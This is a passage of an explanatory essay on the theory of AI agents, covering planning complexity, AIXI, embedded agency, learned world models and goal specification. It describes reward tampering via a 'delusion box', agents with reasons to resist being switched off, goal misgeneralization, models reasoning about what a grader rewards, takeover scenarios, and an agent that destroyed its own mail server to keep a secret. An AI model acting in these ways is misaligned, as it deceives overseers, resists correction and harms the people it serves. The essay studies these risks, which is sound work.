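An agent could try to avoid needing the table by looking ahead only from its current state. Suppose it has 10 possible actions at every step and wants the best sequence of 20. There are 10²⁰ sequences. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and each extra step would multiply that time by ten.

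Chance makes planning even harder, because the agent needs a plan for every way its actions might turn out. If each action can have two results, a 20-step plan has to cover about a million situations. With ten choices in each situation, the number of possible plans has more than a million digits.

Gridworlds avoid this because different paths lead to the same squares. On a ten-by-ten board with four possible moves, there are about 10¹² sequences of 20 moves, but after each move the agent can only be on one of 100 squares. A square's value at a given step doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so working backwards requires only 2,000 values, 100 for each step. Looking ahead takes so much computation only when different paths lead to different states, as different series of decisions in a firm usually do.

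The agent on the board can also see which square it is on. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. It adds a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent receives only the observations. To choose well, it has to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in.

Take the office robot that has to find out whether mail is waiting. Suppose the chance is 1/2 at first, and the sensor misses waiting mail one time in five but never reports mail that isn't there. After one look that finds nothing, the probability of mail is

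(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6,

and after a second it is about 4%. The robot must now decide whether a third look is worth the time, a question that never comes up for an agent that sees everything. If we treat beliefs as states, the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP again, but one with infinitely many states, since a belief about a single yes-or-no fact can be any number from 0 to 1.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how much harder exact planning becomes when part of the state is hidden. When the agent sees the whole state, known methods find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. This helps the firm little, because its MDP is astronomically large. When the agent sees only part of the state and acts for a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that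 a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size and no limit on time. Computer scientists generally expect the time needed for such problems to grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case.

Settling for a simple policy still leaves a hard planning problem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a small description is in a lower complexity class, NP^PP, but is still among the hardest problems in that class. Even calculating how well a given small policy would do is hard in this sense.

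Planning can become undecidable when the run has no fixed end. In 1999 Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. The later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, states that this result holds when the agent acts over an infinite or indefinite time and has only probabilistic information about the state.

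Agents that discount future rewards can still plan approximately when finding an exact solution is undecidable. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, all the rewards after the hundredth step add less than 0.0003 to the total value. A planner that can tolerate an error of 0.001 can therefore ignore them and solve a finite problem, though this may be slow. Whether the exact value lies above or below a threshold remains undecidable. Decidability also depends on the question being asked. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) reports that an algorithm can decide whether any policy for an ordinary POMDP can reach a goal state.

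### AIXI

The planner in a POMDP still has a correct list of the world's possible states and knows how they change. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts without either. It treats every computer program as a possible environment that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It keeps the programs whose output matches everything it has seen so far, and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13, the shorter one gets eight times the weight and so a probability of 8/9. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest score:

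score(policy) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × (total reward the policy would earn in q)

where the sum runs over all the programs q that fit.

No computer can calculate this score. There are infinitely many programs, and AIXI would have to run each one to find out whether it fits. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can always distinguish these from programs that are just slow.

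Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* offers a computable substitute called AIXItl, which does better than any other agent whose program has at most l bits and uses at most t units of time per step. Its own running time is of the order of t × 2^l. For a program of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is already around 10³⁰¹.

According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), no procedure can approximate AIXI's choices through successive guesses that are guaranteed to settle eventually on the right ones. Such a procedure does exist for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward, but there is no general way to know when its guesses have settled.

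### What an embedded agent loses

Demski and Garrabrant's main objection to AIXI is that it defines good reasoning only for an agent much larger than its world. AIXI's computing needs bother them less, since a theorist can learn from a model that nobody could run. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in, and many of its guarantees require the true world to be on the list. Emmy, their embedded agent, can't include the true world on her list, because a full model of it would include a full model of herself, which alone would be as big as she is.

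A Bayesian whose hypotheses don't include the true world still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. But its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities and its beliefs about what causes what can be badly wrong.

The loss affects coherence directly. An ideal Bayesian's choices on Monday and Tuesday follow from one set of beliefs, updated in one fixed way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the standard justification for this updating is, in effect, that only it completely prevents Monday's actions from working against Tuesday's. An embedded agent cannot always update this way, because it will think of possibilities it had not listed and notice consequences of its beliefs that it had missed. The corridor agent's consistency over time came from a table of values. No current theory explains how an agent like Emmy should achieve that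 consistency.

An agent that knows its own program can fail even at a trivial choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent, which wants only money and can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Suppose there were a proof of "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". The agent would find it and take the 5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because logic counts any "if" statement about something that never happens as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem this guarantees that a proof exists. So the agent takes the 5. More time to think does not help, because the agent makes this mistake only if it has enough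 time to find the proof.

Attempts to repair AIXI have had partial success. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* analyses a version that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In a world that simply repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever learning the rule reliably. It is an open question whether the agent would choose such a sequence. Adjusting its probabilities restores learning in deterministic worlds. A more elaborate repair, reflective AIXI, handles worlds that contain agents like itself but still requires unlimited computation.

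### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton extend the observation about size to learning in their big world hypothesis. They hold that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Amii, a Canadian institute that hosted a talk by Javed, explains in *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) that such an agent could not represent the best policy even after seeing unlimited data. Javed therefore favours algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning. An agent in a big world keeps adjusting a rough solution to its current situation instead of learning one for the whole environment.

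Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give this a formal basis. They model the agent as a small machine running inside a much larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that update by simple local rules. As long as the machine interacts with the rest of the grid only through its inputs and outputs, its situation is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states, however large the machine is. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but they measure success by the agent's ability to keep adapting, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to an agent with a different goal, such as running a factory.

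The hypothesis is relevant to the claim that coherent agents are hard to build. An agent that never stops revising its policy has no final policy to assess for coherence, and it may treat the same situation differently at different times. This need not be a fault, since the agent may be pursuing the same goal with better methods. The worry about coherence applies when the agent also has to compress the goal and understands it through categories that shift as it learns.

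Giving an agent more memory does not necessarily improve its decisions if its environment also becomes more complex. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies agents whose memory grows along with the complexity of their problem. If memory grows faster than complexity, the best achievable loss falls to zero. If it grows at the same rate or more slowly, errors persist, and under a further assumption performance eventually gets worse even though the agent has more memory. This second case could apply to AI systems that operate among other AI systems, since improvements to these systems also make each one's environment harder to model.

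*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that must handle new tasks without practice, contrasts the big world hypothesis with some researchers' opposing view that neural networks trained on different data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. If they are, agents could train inside that model and then work in the real world without further practice. Even in a world that no agent can master, adding capacity may keep improving an agent's performance. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) requires this of any realistic test environment and gives the example of an agent whose error halves whenever its capacity doubles, so it keeps improving but never becomes ideal.

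### How planners manage anyway

The hardness results describe the worst case. To prove them, theorists construct environments that encode difficult logical puzzles, and ordinary environments may not resemble these. The results also apply to people, who manage to run companies under partial observability without solving POMDPs exactly. To compete with people, a machine only has to plan better than they do, and no complexity theorem rules that out.

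Planning time also doesn't have to depend on the number of states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent has a simulator which, given any state and action, returns a random next state and a reward. The agent tries each action a few times in the simulator from its current state, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each state. After acting, it repeats the process from its new state. With two actions and three samples of each, there are 6 simulated states one step ahead and 36 two steps ahead.

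The number of states doesn't matter because the agent needs only the average value of what follows each action. A modest sample estimates an average well, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one.

The price is the horizon. Ten steps ahead, the same tree has 60 million states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the cost at roughly

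(number of actions / ε)^H

calls to the simulator, where ε is the loss of value that the agent will tolerate and H is its effective planning horizon. With 10 actions, rewards up to 1, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, H is about 44 and the cost is about 10⁸⁸, almost as bad as the firm's table. With γ at 0.99, H is nearly 700.

Kearns and colleagues proved that no planner can avoid exponential growth without further assumptions. For example, if the task is to open a lock with a 20-digit combination, and the simulator reveals only whether the lock has opened, a planner has to try combinations until one works. The result matters for the catastrophe argument because that argument is about agents with long horizons, but few real tasks are like the lock. A person building a house or a business can usually tell long before the end whether things are going well.

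More recent work derives guarantees from such structure. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one common set of possible next states at each step and evaluates all the candidate actions against it, where the older method draws a separate set for each action. Under suitable conditions, the computation required then grows only polynomially with the horizon. The method also beat tree-based planners on long simulated control tasks. The most important condition for the guarantee is overlap, meaning that different actions must lead to similar ranges of next states. This is a weaker form of the feature that made the ten-by-ten board easy. Overlap is plausible for a robot arm, whose possible movements all end in nearby positions, but less so for a company choosing between two mergers.

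Two results offer partial remedies for hidden state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng show in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that if an agent only has to choose from a restricted class of strategies, the amount of simulated experience it needs can be finite even in an infinitely large POMDP. According to a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues, cited in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, a simple learner of limited size falls short of the best unlimited agent by an amount that depends on the learner's size and the environment's complexity. Neither result guarantees good performance, since every strategy in the class may be poor and the shortfall may be large.

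Abstraction probably helps most in practice. If a planner can divide the 20 steps into four stages of five, and knows what each stage has to achieve, it compares 100,000 sequences per stage, or 400,000 in all, instead of 10²⁰. People plan journeys this way, choosing a flight before working out how to get to the airport. The saving depends on the stages fitting together, and a planner that divides the task badly can complete every stage and still fail.

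### World models that agents learn

Most agents start without a simulator, so they must learn one. A learned world model is usually a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. It typically works on a compressed description of the situation, so it needn't predict every pixel of a video frame. The agent then practises or plans in imagined sequences called rollouts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, reports that agents trained this way can match or beat agents without an explicit world model on Atari games, simulated control tasks and Minecraft. None of these agents had an exact model of its environment, so approximate planning works in some environments where exact methods fail.

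Sarah Constantin's case against catastrophe included the claim that language models lack adequate world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent cannot lack one. Their agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. It counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any such agent, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the one it pursues indicates which is easier to achieve. Enough of these choices pin down the probability P of any given transition to within

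√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even chance and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, though an agent whose goals cover only the next step needs no model.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

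Both sides can use the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise across real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which supports the critics. But it also means that anyone who builds an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals has already overcome this difficulty, whether or not they set out to build a world model. The proof covers only finite environments that the agent observes fully, so it leaves out the embedded agents for whom modelling is hardest. It also allows large relative errors about rare events. These errors could matter for the catastrophe argument, because a plan to take control from humans would depend on many events that had rarely or never happened in training.

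A model that predicts one step accurately can be useless over fifty, because each prediction in a rollout becomes the input to the next. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies existing errors by L, the error after H steps grows roughly like εL^H/(L − 1) when L is above 1. The exact sum is ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). With ε at 0.01 and L at 1.1, the error can reach about 0.16 after ten steps and more than 11 after fifty. If L is 0.9, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 0.1. The reliability of a long rollout therefore depends as much on whether the environment magnifies errors as on how accurate the model is.

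Planning can make a model's errors more harmful, because a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted value, and some sequences score highly only because the model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that choose routes that could never succeed in reality. A more thorough search can make the problem worse, since it finds more of the model's mistakes.

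Designers can limit the damage in several ways. One well-known method, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), starts its rollouts from real situations and extends them from a single step to 25 as training proceeds. Other systems make coarse predictions over long periods, so that fewer predictions depend on earlier ones. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compares two kinds of text-based model that differ only in whether they reuse their predictions as input. When the researchers planted a false fact in the model's description of the world, the effect of the error persisted in the model that reused its predictions but faded in the one that reasoned through the whole sequence of steps at once. The model that reasoned through the whole sequence was also more accurate over long horizons, and further training did not close the gap.

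Longer imagined rollouts sometimes help despite the errors. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robot policies improved as the rollouts got longer, across the whole range tested, possibly because longer rollouts more often reached a successful ending that the policy could learn from. The tasks were for a robot arm and had a clear test of success, so the results don't show that a model could imagine a year of a company's affairs. Still, they suggest that the length at which rollouts stop being useful depends on the method. An agent can also observe the real world between steps and plan again, although mistakes in its earlier actions may then accumulate.

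### One gap, two uses

Critics cite the gap between ideal and embedded agents as a reason to doubt the catastrophe argument. Demski and Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long concerned with AI catastrophe, see the same gap as a reason for concern. They argue that theories that separate the agent from its world break down further as AI systems become smarter, and that developers who rely on these theories will not understand what they have built. They are criticising the concepts available to developers, not predicting that future machines will be bad at modelling the world.

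These two uses are compatible if the critics claim only that exact planning is impossible for an embedded agent. People made long-range plans for thousands of years without any theory of how a bounded mind should plan, and a machine could do the same with approximations that nobody knows how to analyse. Its makers would still be unable to predict what it would do in a new situation. But if the critics mean that no embedded agent can act consistently for long in a big world, then no machine could carry out a long plan against human resistance, as happens in the most alarming scenarios. Demski and Garrabrant's puzzles would then matter mainly for preventing accidents.

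Some faults support both positions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subsystem to make money for that goal. If the subsystem cares only about money, it may damage the world to get more. A critic would call the whole agent incoherent, a safety researcher would say it contains a misaligned part, and both would be right. The danger depends on how competent the subsystem is by itself.

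The gap also affects anyone who wants to check an agent's plans before it acts. Several safety proposals rely on a predictive model to do this. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent itself, and this model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model can be good enough for short-range control while missing harm that lies beyond its reliable horizon. An agent that plans with such a model could cause harm that neither it nor an inspector using the same model would foresee.

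If ideal theory fails for embedded agents, theorems about optimal policies can't show that these agents will seek power. But critics who argue that coherent goal-directed behaviour is hard because exact planning is impossible have to explain why governments and companies, which are also smaller than the world they act in, have still carried out plans that take decades.

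## Giving an agent a stable goal about the outside world

An agent needs a goal, however well it plans. In a gridworld, the designer marks one square as the goal, and the simulator gives the reward when the agent gets there. A company that wants an agent to keep its customers satisfied can't mark the goal this way. The agent needs a concept of a satisfied customer that covers cases nobody thought to list. It also has to recognise one from ratings, complaints and repeat orders, which are all it sees. And its goal has to be satisfied customers rather than high ratings, because it could get high ratings by writing them itself.

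The corridor agent had none of these problems because its goal, its concept of the goal and the signal that it had arrived were all the same entry in a table. When these three are separate, an agent can fail in ways that better planning will not fix.

### Tampering with the signal

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) put a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its world. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which can replace the world's output before the agent sees it. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. The agents are variants of AIXI, so they reason ideally, and any failure comes from their goals.

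One of them wants reward, which arrives as a number between 0 and 1 among its inputs. It can program the box to report a 1 at every step. It doesn't know at first whether a box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to one, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if it would earn the maximum in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

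P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but an agent that becomes sure enough about the box always switches.

Replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the goal is a condition on what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent aims to succeed soon, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It has access to a box that lets it write its own observations. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and real work takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that this will work is above 1/128. Another agent aims to predict its inputs correctly, and it programs the box to send a predictable sequence. Only an agent whose goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids constant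 use of the box, since it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

A critic of the catastrophe argument might find this reassuring, because an agent that feeds itself perfect scores has no obvious reason to take over anything. Muehlhauser and Helm take the danger seriously, but they partly agree in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They say that an agent seeking only reward may hijack its own reward and may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. They worry instead about agents that value states of the world.

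But Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent then gets its perfect score only while its code survives. In a simplified case, its best policy was identical to that of an agent that aimed only to survive. A goal-seeking agent might seek safety before it activated the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. These are informal arguments about ideal agents, but they show that an agent can lose interest in its task and still have a reason to resist being switched off.

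The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed defining the utility function over the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. Such an agent can predict that the box would change what it sees but leave the customers as dissatisfied as before, so it gains nothing by tampering. However, the agent now depends on its model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

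### When the model changes

An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model entirely, and a goal defined in terms of the old one may then refer to nothing. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. In De Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer refers to anything in its model.

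AIXI avoids the crisis because it values a reward that comes through its inputs, and the form of its inputs never changes. But this also gives it an incentive to tamper with those inputs, which exposes it to the delusion box. A designer can remove that incentive by tying the goal to the outside world, but then has to keep the goal's meaning stable some other way.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model of the world into its new one. For example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc looks for a table that gives the probability that each new square corresponds to each old one. With a good table, translating a new square into the old model, taking a step there and translating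 back gives nearly the same result as taking the step in the new model, and the same holds in the other direction. The two models should also agree about what the agent would see.

A computer search from ten random starting points found several candidate tables. The best one matched each new end square with the old square at the same end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still values the right end at 1 and every other square at 0, as most people would expect.

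The result would have been less clear for an agent that wanted to stand on the old third square. Under the same table, it would value the new fourth square at 1 and the middle square at about 0.5, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether its designer would have wanted this. The goal of reaching the right end was easier to carry over because the agent could see when it was there. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

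People go through such crises too. Someone who learns quantum mechanics still wants a warm bedroom, presumably because "warm" remains a useful concept at the scale of bedrooms. But chemists who hoped to isolate phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, had to give up that goal. So a change of model doesn't always destroy a goal, and goals about ordinary objects are probably among the safer ones. Sarah Constantin's demand for goals that survive a change of concepts matters most for an agent whose goal depends on a concept that science later abandons or splits.

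### A goal that fits only the training

Developers seldom write a goal into a modern agent by hand. They reward behaviour and rely on training to produce a goal, which may match the intended one only in the situations that training covered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes agents whose skills break down in a new setting from agents that keep their skills but use them to pursue a different goal. The second kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation, and the paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

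Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

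The agent did pick up some coins on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels. A baseline that moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The original experiment bears directly on coherence because two parts of the agent's network learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chose actions learned a direction, while the critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead, also learned to value a location. These substitutes were consistent with each other throughout training, so nothing corrected the difference.

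More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a designer has to know which coincidences to remove from training, and a complex environment contains many. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or is rewarded more often. Food and love are such substitutes for humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants.

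A different remedy changes what training optimises. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training that maximises average reward does little to correct it. Minimax regret training instead minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level, and this agent's shortfall is large on the level where the coin has moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In gridworlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods can also measure regret only in situations the training environment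 can produce.

These unintended goals can be fairly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Most of them learned to pursue one object and then another. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects a hundred times each. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen. By their definition, which is narrower than the usual one, an agent is coherent if each object can be given a single score and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the rest, where guessing would give 50%. Training had never required the agents to have consistent preferences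 between two objects.

Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the later goal shared no features with them, and reversing the stages could change their final preferences considerably. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour. Colour had more influence on a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have predicted from the reward alone which feature an agent would come to value, though Brown and Young could predict preferences fairly well by simulating an agent's training history.

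The maze results show that an agent can consistently pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, which counts against critics who expect its behaviour to become incoherent. The results are weak evidence about how an agent would behave in a company or a laboratory, because objects that differ only in colour and shape are much easier to rank than the options it would face there.

### Loosemore's argument

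Richard Loosemore thinks the agents in the most alarming AI stories could never become clever enough to be dangerous. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI that is meant to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, despite their protests. Loosemore traces such stories to one design, the "Canonical Logical AI". It represents both the world and its goal as logical statements, breaks the goal into subgoals and acts to maximise expected utility.

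A highly intelligent system of this kind would know that it makes mistakes, because its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. When everyone, including its programmers, objects to the drip, it has overwhelming evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. In the story it carries on anyway, so it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that such a machine would presumably have ignored inconvenient evidence about everything else throughout its development, and so would never have learned enough to outwit anyone.

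Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which a great many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as possible. Its motives work the same way as its thoughts, and it has no master statement of its goal. A plan to drug everybody would conflict with thousands of things the system knows about happiness, consent and medicine, and no single mistaken sentence could outweigh them all. Loosemore points out that about seven billion intelligences of roughly this type already existed, in the form of humans, while no general-purpose Canonical Logical AI did.

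*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion among readers of the essay, contains the usual reply. The AI in the story can doubt all its factual beliefs. It hears the protests, updates on them and correctly concludes that its programmers regard the goal as a mistake. It still pursues the goal, because that goal is to make people happy, as its code defines happiness, and not to do what its programmers meant. Humans do something similar when they learn what evolution selected them for and keep using contraception.

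Loosemore answered with a robot gardener that has to pick strawberries and whose planning system selects a flamethrower. The robot knows that the strawberries will arrive as charcoal and goes ahead anyway. This example doesn't answer the reply, because charcoal fails the gardener's own goal. An agent that doubted its beliefs but kept its goal would put the flamethrower down. Putting people on the drip, however, does satisfy the happiness goal as written. Loosemore's argument therefore works against an agent that cannot notice when its plans are failing, which would indeed be stupid, but not against one that competently pursues a badly written goal.

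Part of the argument still holds. Someone in the same discussion observed that there is little risk if the same software both understands human values and carries out plans, and that the risk arises when these are separate. An agent that interpreted "happiness" with the understanding it uses for everything else could hardly misread that one word so badly and read all the others well. The drip story therefore needs a goal whose definition is unaffected by what the agent learns. But another reader noted that an agent that keeps revising its goal may end up with one its designers would not recognise.

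Loosemore's forecast about design has held up well. The most capable systems are large neural networks, which resemble a swarm of weak constraints far more than a logical reasoner with a goal statement. Loosemore also expected swarm systems to be inherently stable, but the evidence for that is weaker. The CoinRun agent was a neural network with no goal statement, but it still ran competently past the coin.

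### Many motives instead of one

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, proposed in 2022 that human values come from many learned influences, or shards, each active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke, and over time this builds a friendship shard that influences later decisions. The theory may also apply to AI systems, since developers train them by reinforcement too. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced its interview with Pope with the question of whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

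Some newer evidence fits the idea that models contain a mishmash of separate motives. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared how four models answered multiple-choice questions about value conflicts with how they acted when the same conflicts arose in tasks they carried out as agents. The same model often had very different priorities in the two formats. This means that a questionnaire is a poor guide to what an agent will pursue. It doesn't prove that the models contain separate motives, because people also describe themselves differently from how they act.

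*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model deliberately built with two such motives. It answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model came to answer only as Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were the same. Training had selected one existing policy and suppressed the other, and had hardly changed what the model could do.

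In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. These models are artificial, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces anything similar. But they show that a developer could see steadily better results on the training tasks while the model's behaviour elsewhere got worse.

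A mind made of many motives can still keep to one project. *shard theory is it true for humans* retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, then to model where it might be. By then the baby is using memory and planning to serve a motive that began in one situation. Likewise, people save ten years for a house, found religions and run empires without precisely specified goals. The person saving for a house has no definition of "house" that settles whether a houseboat counts. Several motives favour the house, and a monthly bank transfer keeps the project going when none of them is active.

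Unlike a maximiser's projects, such projects can be interrupted by other motives. The saver, for example, will spend the deposit if a child falls ill. An AI with many motives might similarly drop a harmful plan that conflicted with something else it cared about, but only if training has produced the right competing motives. The theory doesn't define precisely what counts as a shard, so it offers little help in checking whether it has.

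### Goals in ordinary language

Developers now give most agents their goals in plain words, which solves much of the problem of giving an agent the concepts its goal depends on. A language model doesn't need a definition of "strawberry", and its understanding of "satisfied customer" covers many cases its users never considered. Ordinary words also tend to outlast changes of theory, as "warm" did when the theory of heat changed.

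An older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that brings about whichever future scores highest on a function its user has written. It comes with a regret button, and every function automatically gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses it. When the user tries to get their mother out of a burning building, the machine brings about a future in which a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button. A person asked to rescue her would infer the rest of the request, and current language models can usually infer it too.

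A system can understand a request without being motivated to carry it out, as the reply to Loosemore argued. Developers try to close this gap by training on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, which Brown and Young list among the stages meant to shape a system's values. But this training also covers a limited set of situations, so the resulting motive can misgeneralise like any other. The system may also learn to pursue the training signal instead of the principles. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models reasoning about what a grader would probably reward.

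Plain language also leaves duties unranked. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent had to obey its owner and also keep a secret for somebody else. It destroyed its own mail server to protect the secret, apparently without realising the obvious side effect that its owner would lose email too. It could have taken a milder step, such as asking the other person to change their password. The agent knew what the words meant, but nobody had told it how much weight to give the secret. A designer who writes a utility function has to set that weight in advance, whereas an instruction in English leaves the agent to decide it on the spot, perhaps differently each time. Over a long run, the agent may also drift away from the instruction.

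## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent with a workable plan and the right goal can still fail, because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model, every step has the same probability e of a fatal error, meaning one that ruins the whole task, and errors at different steps are independent. The agent then gets through n steps with probability

success = (1 − e)ⁿ

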